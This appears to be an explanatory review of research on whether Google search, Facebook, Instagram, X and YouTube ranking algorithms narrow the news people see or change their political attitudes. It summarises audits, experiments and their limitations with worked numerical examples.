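| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
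| Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| People followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| People visited anywhere | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The largest gap, 0.206, is only about a quarter of the distance between *The New York Times* and Fox News. The percentages for unreliable news are harder to compare across rows, because the top row counts results pages with at least one unreliable site.

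After the researchers allowed for people's age, other characteristics and the wording of their searches, party had no consistent relationship with the partisanship of the news Google showed. However, strong Republicans clicked on outlets that leaned further right than those independents clicked on, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats' clicks did not clearly differ from those of independents.

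The results page still matters more than the paper's title suggests. If people had clicked without regard to politics, the gap in their clicks would have roughly matched the gap in what Google showed them. On that assumption, differences in the results account for nearly 60% of the gap in clicks from Google in 2018 and nearly 40% in 2020. Much of the difference in results probably comes from people typing different searches, which is partly their own choice. The gap across all browsing also reflects more than choice, since it includes visits that began on Facebook and other sites that rank what they show.

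Another weakness of the 2018 comparison is that the clicks and the results pages cover different periods. Robertson and colleagues took that year's clicks from people's Google account histories, which went back to before the extension was installed. In 2020 they recorded clicks and results pages over the same period and found the same pattern.

Everyone in the study was a volunteer using a desktop or laptop computer. In 2018 the researchers deliberately recruited many strong partisans, who made up 63% of the sample. They had partisanship scores for only 22% of the news sites on their list, though these probably included most of the popular ones. Because they scored whole sites, the study would also miss any tendency for Google to show conservatives and liberals different articles from the same newspaper.

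### How much results differ between users

Older audits also found that Google tailored its results less than many people feared. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues extended their 2013 audit in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). They paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run a list of searches, and compared the results.

Two people can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. The search engine may have updated its index between their searches, or different data centres may have handled them. A previous search can also change the results. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters from a computer in Boston, Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii.

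After allowing for such noise, Hannák and colleagues found that personalisation changed 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's. The differences were more common near the bottom of the page, where few people click, and largest for politics, news and local businesses.

To find the cause, the researchers created accounts with different profiles and histories of searching, clicking and browsing. Only login status and the computer's location made a measurable difference. This is a little puzzling, because the test with real users had already controlled for location and still found differences. Perhaps a real person's years of searches affect the results in ways that a newly invented history can't.

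Later audits also found that search results vary by location, according to *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019). Location alone could create a small partisan difference in results, since American Democrats and Republicans tend to live in different places.

The evidence on whether search engines tailor results to a user's politics is mixed. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit that found tailored results in searches about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, reviews earlier audits. Some older ones found that a user's political profile had no significant effect, while newer ones suggest that it can influence the slant of the results, especially in the news listings at the top of the page. Christo Wilson, who worked on both Hannák's audit and Robertson's study, told Stening that his group had never found Google "strongly personalizing" results by party.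 The newer audits and Wilson could both be right if the effect is small.

### Letting readers choose their sources

David Lazer, another member of both teams, told Stening in 2023 that Google could plausibly move the news sites a person already visits to the top of their results, and that people might be happier if it did, but that it didn't do this. Google now does something similar for people who ask for it.

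Google launched Preferred Sources in the United States and India in August 2025 (Osborn, 2025, *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*). A user taps a star beside the Top Stories box and picks outlets, whose articles then appear there more often. The feature became available worldwide in April 2026. By then people had chosen more than 200,000 sites, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026). In May, Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational version of search.

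In early December 2026, Google merged Preferred Sources with the "follow" button in its Discover feed and called the result Favorites. Earlier choices carry over automatically, according to Google's announcement, quoted in *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026). Someone who followed a partisan magazine in Discover before the merger may therefore see more of it in Top Stories without having asked to.

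Use of Preferred Sources grew more than sevenfold during 2026, according to Google figures cited in *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover* (Keverenge, 2026). Without a starting number, this doesn't show whether many or few people use the feature. Six months after the launch, publishers had no data on how it affected their search traffic, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*.

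Google also says readers are twice as likely to click through to a site after they mark it as preferred. Some of the increase may come from the higher placement. Given the position bias D'Ignazi and colleagues measured for news articles, moving a story up eight places would double its clicks even if readers liked it no better. In a box with only a few stories, appearing at all matters even more. People may also mark a site when their interest in it is already growing, perhaps after subscribing. Google could separate these explanations by delaying the ranking change for a random half of the people who mark a site.

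Preferred Sources personalises rankings, but Eli Pariser's complaint about filter bubbles hardly applies because readers opt in knowingly. The feature is closer to Cass Sunstein's "Daily Me". But if Google counts the extra clicks like any others, an outlet with many committed fans could also rise in the rankings for searchers who never chose it.

The feature also complicates the question that Robertson and colleagues asked. If they repeated their study now, they might find a wider partisan gap in what Google shows people, and part of it would come from readers' own settings. They would need to record those settings to avoid attributing their effect to the algorithm.

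### News diets across the web

Search is only one way to reach news, so other researchers have looked at everything people read online. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) used records from Microsoft's Bing Toolbar for March to May 2013. They narrowed 1.2 million American users to 50,000 who read news regularly.

The researchers estimated each outlet's "conservative share", the fraction of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. They inferred this from how the outlet's popularity varied between Democratic and Republican counties. *The New York Times* had a conservative share of 0.31, CNN 0.42, NBC News 0.50 and Fox News 0.59. The researchers defined segregation as the expected difference in conservative share between outlets that two randomly chosen people visited.

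Search engines and social media were associated with more segregation than direct visits were, but also with more reading from the side a person liked less. Both can happen at once. Suppose Ann goes directly to CNN and Bob goes directly to NBC News. Their average conservative shares differ by 0.08, and neither reads anything from the other's outlet. When they search, Ann reads four stories from *The New York Times* for every one from Fox News, and Bob does the reverse. Their averages now differ by 0.17, even though each gets a fifth of their stories from the outlet the other prefers.

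The comparison doesn't show that search or social media caused the difference, because people may use them for different kinds of stories. The effects were also modest. Direct visits to outlets for ordinary reporting made up 75% of traffic, while opinion pieces made up only 6%. About a third of opinion reading came through search or social media, and social media was associated with a larger increase in segregation for those articles.

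Another way to measure division is by how much two groups' reading overlaps. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Guess found that the distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' news diets overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by about 50% in 2016. As a simplified example, suppose one group is 30% left-leaning readers, 60% centrist and 10% right-leaning, while the other is 10%, 50% and 40%. Adding the smaller figure in each category gives an overlap of 10 + 50 + 10, or 70%. The lower figure in the study comes from a presidential election year, and two years are too few to show a lasting trend.

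Low segregation in news overall can hide larger divisions in political news, since liberals and conservatives have little reason to choose different sources for non-political news such as weather forecasts. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (Mangold, Schoch and Stier, 2024) examined the browsing of 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States between March and June 2019, using a trained program to separate political articles from the rest.

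In every country, left-leaning and right-leaning people differed more in their political reading than in their other news reading. They differed most in the United States, where many conservatives relied heavily on Fox News or outlets further to the right. But politics was a small part of most people's browsing. In each country, at least half of the participants never spent more than two minutes on any political article in three months.

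Mangold and colleagues also found that, on average, a single political camp (left, centre or right) supplied from over 75% to over 90% of a person's political news, depending on the country and the minimum visit length counted. These figures probably overstate how one-sided people are, since someone who reads two camps equally would appear completely one-sided half the time if the researchers had only two of their visits.

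Mangold and colleagues found that the left-right gap in political news was smallest when people came through web portals, larger when they came through Facebook or Twitter, and largest when they came through search engines or went directly to a site. The large gap for search may be consistent with Robertson's finding that Google showed partisans similar news, because Mangold and colleagues identified a visit's source from the previous site in the browsing history. Someone who typed "Fox News" into Google and clicked the top result would therefore count as arriving by search, although they had already chosen the outlet. Flaxman and colleagues counted such searches as direct visits.

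*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) is more favourable to Google, reporting that visits through Google brought outlets a more politically mixed audience than other visits did. Participants placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10, and the average variance within an outlet's audience was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. These figures cover news visits in general, while Mangold's finding is about political articles, so the two don't directly conflict.

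Online data also leave out television, which has a larger news audience in the United States. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, make this criticism of research that finds only a small minority of Americans in political silos. A person with a balanced browsing history may still watch one partisan channel every evening, which search rankings would not explain.

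### A small group with many clicks

Guess found that a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of traffic to slanted websites. He estimates that perhaps 10% of social media users live in politically isolated bubbles, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The other 90% either read more credible news or pay little attention to politics.

Unreliable news had a similarly small audience in Robertson's study. In both years, about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable sites. In 2020, 7% of participants, or about 33 people, made 90% of the clicks from Google to these sites. Most of the heaviest readers were older people who identified as strong Republicans.

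A few people like this can change an average a lot. Suppose 10 partisans each read 60 partisan stories a month, and 90 other people each read five mainstream stories. Partisan stories then get 600 of the 1,050 clicks, or 57%, from a tenth of the readers. The mean is 10.5 stories per person, even though most people read five. Robertson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by first calculating a score for each person, so someone who visited a thousand articles counted no more than someone who visited ten.

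A ranking that only counts clicks lacks this protection, so in this example it would treat the partisan stories as more popular and place them higher for everyone. The publisher could draw the same conclusion. Guess points out that heavy engagement gives publishers a reason to produce more of the same content, even though they can't tell how many people account for it. Counting each reader only once per outlet would reduce the partisan share to 10%, but the site would have to recognise returning readers.

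On Google, the effect depends on what the heavy readers search for, because Navboost counts clicks separately for each query. If partisans mostly type unusual phrases, their clicks affect few other people. If they search for a common term like "immigration", they may influence the results for people with no strong views. Partisans who go straight to a favourite site leave no clicks in Google's search logs.

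### What past clicks can hide

Robertson's study found that people click on more partisan news than Google shows them. This pattern can appear even when the ranking makes people's reading much more partisan. Some news coverage, such as Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, nevertheless concluded that the partisanship must come from readers.

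The earlier example of two outlets and two groups of readers, with α at 1, shows how. If the ranking had no influence, each group would give 60% of its clicks to its own side's outlet. The table adds that outlet's "prominence", its share of the ranking score, as a proxy for what people see.

| Weight of the other group's clicks | Own side's prominence | Own side's share of clicks | Increase in clicks due to personalisation |
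|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared ranking) | 50% | 60% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 78% | 84% | 24 points |

In all three cases, people click on more like-minded news than the ranking shows them, so a researcher who compared only the middle two columns would attribute partisan news diets to readers every time. In the last row, however, personalisation has moved 24% of each group's clicks to its own side. The difference between prominence and clicks is also smallest there, because the ranking has come to reflect readers' preferences.

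Robertson's other finding is much stronger evidence in Google's favour. In the last row, the left-wing outlet would have 78% prominence for left-wing readers and 22% for right-wing readers. The difference between strong Democrats' and strong Republicans' Google results was far smaller, so their own past clicks can't have separated their results much, at least in the choice of outlets.

But clicks may still affect the ranking when both parties see similar results. In the earlier vaccine example, everyone saw the same list, yet ranking by clicks raised the lone dissenting site's share of traffic from 15% to 38%. Comparing the parties' results only detects differences between them, so it would miss a ranking that moves partisan or unreliable outlets up for everybody.

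Past results could also influence what people search for. Someone might search for a politician's nickname because an article near the top of last week's results used it. When researchers adjust for the wording of searches, they remove this effect along with genuine differences in interest.

These possibilities don't show that Google made anyone's reading more partisan. Testing them would require a comparison over time. Google could leave click data out of the rankings for a random group of users, then compare their results, searches and reading with everyone else's. People in different groups could still influence each other by sharing articles, but randomising whole regions rather than individual users would reduce that problem.

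Outside researchers could run a weaker test by repeatedly recording the same people's searches and checking whether an outlet rises in the results after it attracts more clicks. They would have to account for news events, which can bring an outlet more clicks and a higher rank at the same time. Navboost learns from 13 months of clicks, so a test lasting one election season could miss much of the effect.

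## Whether feed algorithms change the news people see and what they believe

Google showed Democrats and Republicans much the same outlets, but each person's social media feed is different. It starts with posts from the friends, pages and groups the person follows, and an algorithm picks which ones go near the top. Researchers have changed that ranking for thousands of volunteers, which greatly changed what they saw. On Facebook and Instagram, any effects on political opinions were too small to detect, but two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found small effects.

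### What Facebook filtered out in 2014

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) was an early attempt by researchers at Facebook to separate the effects of friends, ranking and clicking. They studied 10.1 million American users who gave their politics on their profiles, using links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from July 2014 to January 2015. They scored each story by the politics of the people who shared it, and counted it as cross-party if those people were mainly on the other side from the user.

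Friends' sharing gave these users 3.8 billion chances to see a hard news story. They saw one on their screens only 903 million times, so the ranking could have tilted what they saw considerably towards one side. The table shows what share of the news was cross-party at each stage. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's estimates of how much less likely people were to see or click a cross-party story than a like-minded one.

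| Cross-party share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | 23% | 34% |
| Clicked | 21% | 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's choices limited cross-party news more than the algorithm did, but their figures show this only for conservatives. Conservatives were 17% less likely to click a cross-party story, while the ranking made them 5% less likely to see one. Liberals were 6% less likely to click one, and the ranking made them 8% less likely to see one, so the algorithm had a slightly larger effect than their choices. Friends had the largest effect for both groups.

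The effects of choice and algorithm are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Facebook's ranking took into account which websites a person had clicked before, and Facebook recommends friends as well as posts. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, acknowledges that the 2015 conclusion ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations.

### Counting websites or stories

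Messing was writing about a newer study of the same question, in which Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues compared the political news that Facebook users could have seen around the 2020 US election with what they did see. They reported that liberal and conservative audiences were highly segregated, and more so after Facebook's algorithm ranked the news. Messing argues that the increase appears only when researchers measure segregation by website rather than by individual story.

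Suppose liberals' friends share five left-wing YouTube videos and five articles from a left-wing site, while conservatives' friends share the right-wing equivalents. The two groups have no stories in common, but half of each group's links go to the same website, YouTube. If the ranking drops all the videos, the groups no longer have a website in common, and segregation by website doubles from 0.5 to 1 on the usual index, even though segregation by story was already complete.

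Facebook's ranking did not change segregation on average when segregation was measured by story. González-Bailón pointed Messing to a breakdown in which ranking slightly increased segregation for stories posted by users and pages and reduced it for stories posted in groups. Any filter bubble the ranking produced in 2020 was therefore small, though the stories available to be ranked were already highly segregated.

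### Three months with a different feed

The segregation study was part of a project in which 17 outside academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not block the findings, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Three of the project's experiments changed volunteers' feeds from late September to late December 2020.

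In one experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some people's ranked feeds with a list of posts, newest first. The experiment included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the algorithm. On Facebook, political content rose by 15% as a share of the feed and uncivil posts fell by 43%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed. If people scrolled at the same speed, they would have seen about a third more of this content in total, even though they spent less time on the platform.

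A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, since a page that posts 20 times a day appears at the top 20 times. It is therefore not a neutral standard for judging an algorithm.

A related experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. They saw less than half as much political news and 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked on partisan news less, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). But they ended up knowing less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that this was because more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

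Neither experiment detected any effect on political polarisation or other political attitudes.

### Less news from one's own side

The remaining experiment tested the echo chamber idea most directly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common like-minded content was. The typical American user got 50% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 15% from the other side. About one in five got more than three-quarters from their own side.

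The researchers then moved like-minded sources down the feeds of half of 23,377 volunteers. The share of content these volunteers saw from like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36%, while the share from the other side rose from 21% to 28% and the share from sources on neither side rose from 26% to 36%. The volunteers partly made up for the change by liking, sharing and commenting on a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

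Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in any of their eight main measures of attitudes, which included hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th.

The change in news was much smaller than the change in the whole feed. Participants who kept their normal feed saw about 267 posts a day, and about 7% of the posts a typical Facebook user sees are news. That would be about 18 news posts a day, roughly half of them like-minded. Cutting the like-minded ones by a third would remove about three a day. People who also watched television or read news sites might hardly notice the difference.

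Removing political advertisements made no detectable difference either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users over the six weeks before the same election.

### Facebook's emergency changes

While these experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that these changes affected the chronological feed experiment, because it compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that was not Facebook's usual one. Using Meta's data on views of news links, they estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

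Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut such content in the ranked feed by 24%, the gap without them would have been about 32% if they applied from election day onwards, or about 22% if they applied throughout the experiment. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists several changes to the feed algorithm from 29 September to 21 October, so some of the emergency changes may have started before election day.

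On either assumption, the usual algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes may have affected both feeds.

Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had warned in the original paper that a different ranking might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

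The dispute matters less for the findings on attitudes, because the experiment still compared two very different feeds and detected no effect. But it can't show what would have happened if the alternative had been Facebook's normal ranking. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues more broadly that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own categories. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, used Facebook's software to decide who was liberal and who was conservative.

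### Turning X's algorithm on and off

X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one in 2023, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Some users therefore switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, and others switched the other way.

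| Change compared with people who kept their old feed | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans emphasise | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |

All three effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off are. Turning it on moved people's answers on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction overall. The group that could turn it off was three times as large, so a reversal of that size would have been easy to detect. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other one.

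Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. On average, posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, and the shares of both liberal and conservative outlets were less than half as large in the ranked feed. Political activists and entertainment accounts had larger shares there.

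X's ranking had a large effect on exposure to news by moving attention away from news outlets as a group. This differs from Germano and Sobbrio's model, in which a single leader pulls far ahead of the rest. The published figures don't show whether X's ranking also concentrated the remaining news posts on a few outlets.

The researchers think the effects were one-sided because the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they then follow. Once someone follows a conservative activist, the activist's posts keep appearing in the chronological feed too. People who turned the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account, while turning it off made no difference.

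That probably isn't the whole explanation. Even if everyone who followed a conservative account because of the algorithm had also turned against Ukraine's president, that would account for only half of the 7.4-point change. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it over X's default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in serious news than those who started on the algorithmic feed. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in personality.

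### Showing people more or less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment on X, which focused on a particular kind of post. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the study in 2025 under another title.

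A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of them. About a tenth of the posts people normally saw met that standard. After three days of observation, the extension changed people's feeds for a week, pushing these posts far down for some and adding more of them for others.

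Participants then rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Participants, including comparison group | Hostile content seen | Change in warmth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of change in American partisan hostility. But the uncertainty range for each effect comes close to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the effects may not have lasted. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw more hostile posts, and less when they saw fewer, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

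Oddly, pushing down an average of 85 posts a day had about the same effect as adding 11. Perhaps the first few hostile posts matter most, or perhaps the true effects differ more than the estimates do, which is possible given the wide ranges.

The experiment shows that a feed's content can change how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't show that X's normal ranking increases hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a ranking that rewards engagement would probably show people more politics. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. In Germano and colleagues' model, by contrast, extreme items attract the most likes and shares.

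### Why X gave different results

The experiments on Facebook and X changed feeds in very different ways, so they don't contradict each other directly.

| Experiment | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | About 44,000 | 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | None detected |
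| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | More conservative on policy and news |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | 1 week | More or less hostile content | Colder or warmer towards the other party |

On both platforms, switching people from the algorithmic feed they had been using to a chronological one did not detectably change their politics. Nobody in the 2020 experiments turned an algorithm on for the first time, so those experiments couldn't have found the effect that Gauthier and colleagues did. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues avoided giving people more like-minded content, and they note that an increase might have a larger effect than a decrease.

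X users also see much more politics than Facebook users. Nearly half the posts in Gauthier's data were political, while Meta classifies about 7% of what a typical Facebook user sees as political. A change in the ranking of political posts therefore affects far more of an X user's feed.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings towards the other party, probably because they targeted hostile posts directly. Nyhan's change to Facebook only reduced uncivil posts from 3.2% to 2.8% of the feed. Facebook's chronological feed cut them by much more, but it also added political and untrustworthy content, which could have had the opposite effect.

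The surveys also covered different attitudes. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, especially in an election season. People may be easier to persuade about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader they know little about.

### YouTube's recommendations

YouTube suggests videos on its home page and in a sidebar next to the current video. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of these suggestions from viewers' own tastes. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users, choosing mainly those who watched a lot of far-right videos.

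For each real person's viewing history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube would treat them as the same kind of viewer. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always clicked the top video in the sidebar, another picked a sidebar video at random, and the last picked a home page video at random.

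The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, the sidebar showed almost no far-right videos. The home page changed more slowly and still showed a few after 90 moderate videos.

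These results are good evidence that YouTube was not pushing most viewers towards extremes in early 2023. They don't apply to the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce recommendations of borderline content. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which might have affected how the algorithm responded.

The experiment is weaker evidence that partisan viewing comes entirely from viewers' own preferences. As with Google, a ranking can make people's choices more partisan even when they choose more partisan content than it shows them. The real viewers chose videos with YouTube's suggestions in front of them, and some may have discovered their favourite channels through those suggestions.

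For a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and gave people either slanted or balanced recommendations. They found limited effects on people's policy views. Like the week-long experiment on X, the study tested only short-term exposure.

### One user in 10,000

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States when Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment, so their volunteers were about one user in 10,000. Changing the volunteers' feeds barely changed the total clicks, likes and shares each post received. Everyone else's activity still determined which posts were popular, and publishers had no reason to change what they produced.

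In Germano and Sobbrio's model, when one of two outlets is 10% more appealing than the other and α, the strength of position bias, is 0.9, the more appealing outlet gets 72% of the clicks in the long run. A feed redesign that made position matter slightly less could lower α to 0.8.

| Who gets the new feed | Better outlet's share of those users' clicks |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 72% |
| A few volunteers | 70% |
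| Everyone | 62% |

When only a few volunteers get the new feed, their clicks hardly change, because everyone else's clicks keep the better outlet's ranking score as high as before. When everyone gets the new feed, the outlet loses clicks, which lowers its score and loses it more clicks, until it settles at 62%. An experiment on a few volunteers would therefore show an effect of 2 percentage points, although changing the feed for everyone has an effect of 10 points.

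The gap could also be in the opposite direction. On X, news organisations' share of posts was more than twice as high in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. If X switched everyone to a chronological feed, every account would have a reason to post more often, and the extra posts might crowd the news out again.

Even people who leave a platform during an experiment live among others who still use it. In one experiment, people who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became less polarised on an overall index. But Messing points out that the index included participants' exposure to like-minded news, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant without that item. He adds that the 2020 experiments were too imprecise to detect small effects that might build up over years. Those experiments also left Facebook's recommendations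 of friends, pages and groups unchanged.

Studies of changes to a whole platform avoid the problem of scale but have no unaffected group for comparison. The 24% fall that Bagchi reported covers everyone's news views on Facebook, but the amount of election misinformation in circulation was changing at the same time. Germano and colleagues had similar trouble separating the effects of Facebook's 2018 update from those of the Italian election. In D'Ignazi's live rankings, participants' clicks affected what later participants saw, but the site was small and artificial, and the researchers had chosen its articles.

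Google could use its click data to test a new ranking on whole regions. Such a test would include the influence of friends and neighbours, but a national newspaper's incentives would change only partly, because it would still be writing for readers in regions with the old ranking. Changing the ranking for a whole country would test the effect of those incentives too, but it would take many countries to rule out coincidence.

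Outside researchers can't set up such a test themselves. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that experiments on real platforms usually need the company's cooperation, which it rarely gives. The two X experiments didn't need X's cooperation because they used a public setting and a browser extension, but both methods can change only what individual volunteers see.

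Even without running experiments, platforms could help by publishing the date and purpose of each major ranking change. Outsiders could then look for changes in outlets' traffic at those times. Bagchi and colleagues say the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes, and Facebook has not updated the data they used since 2022.
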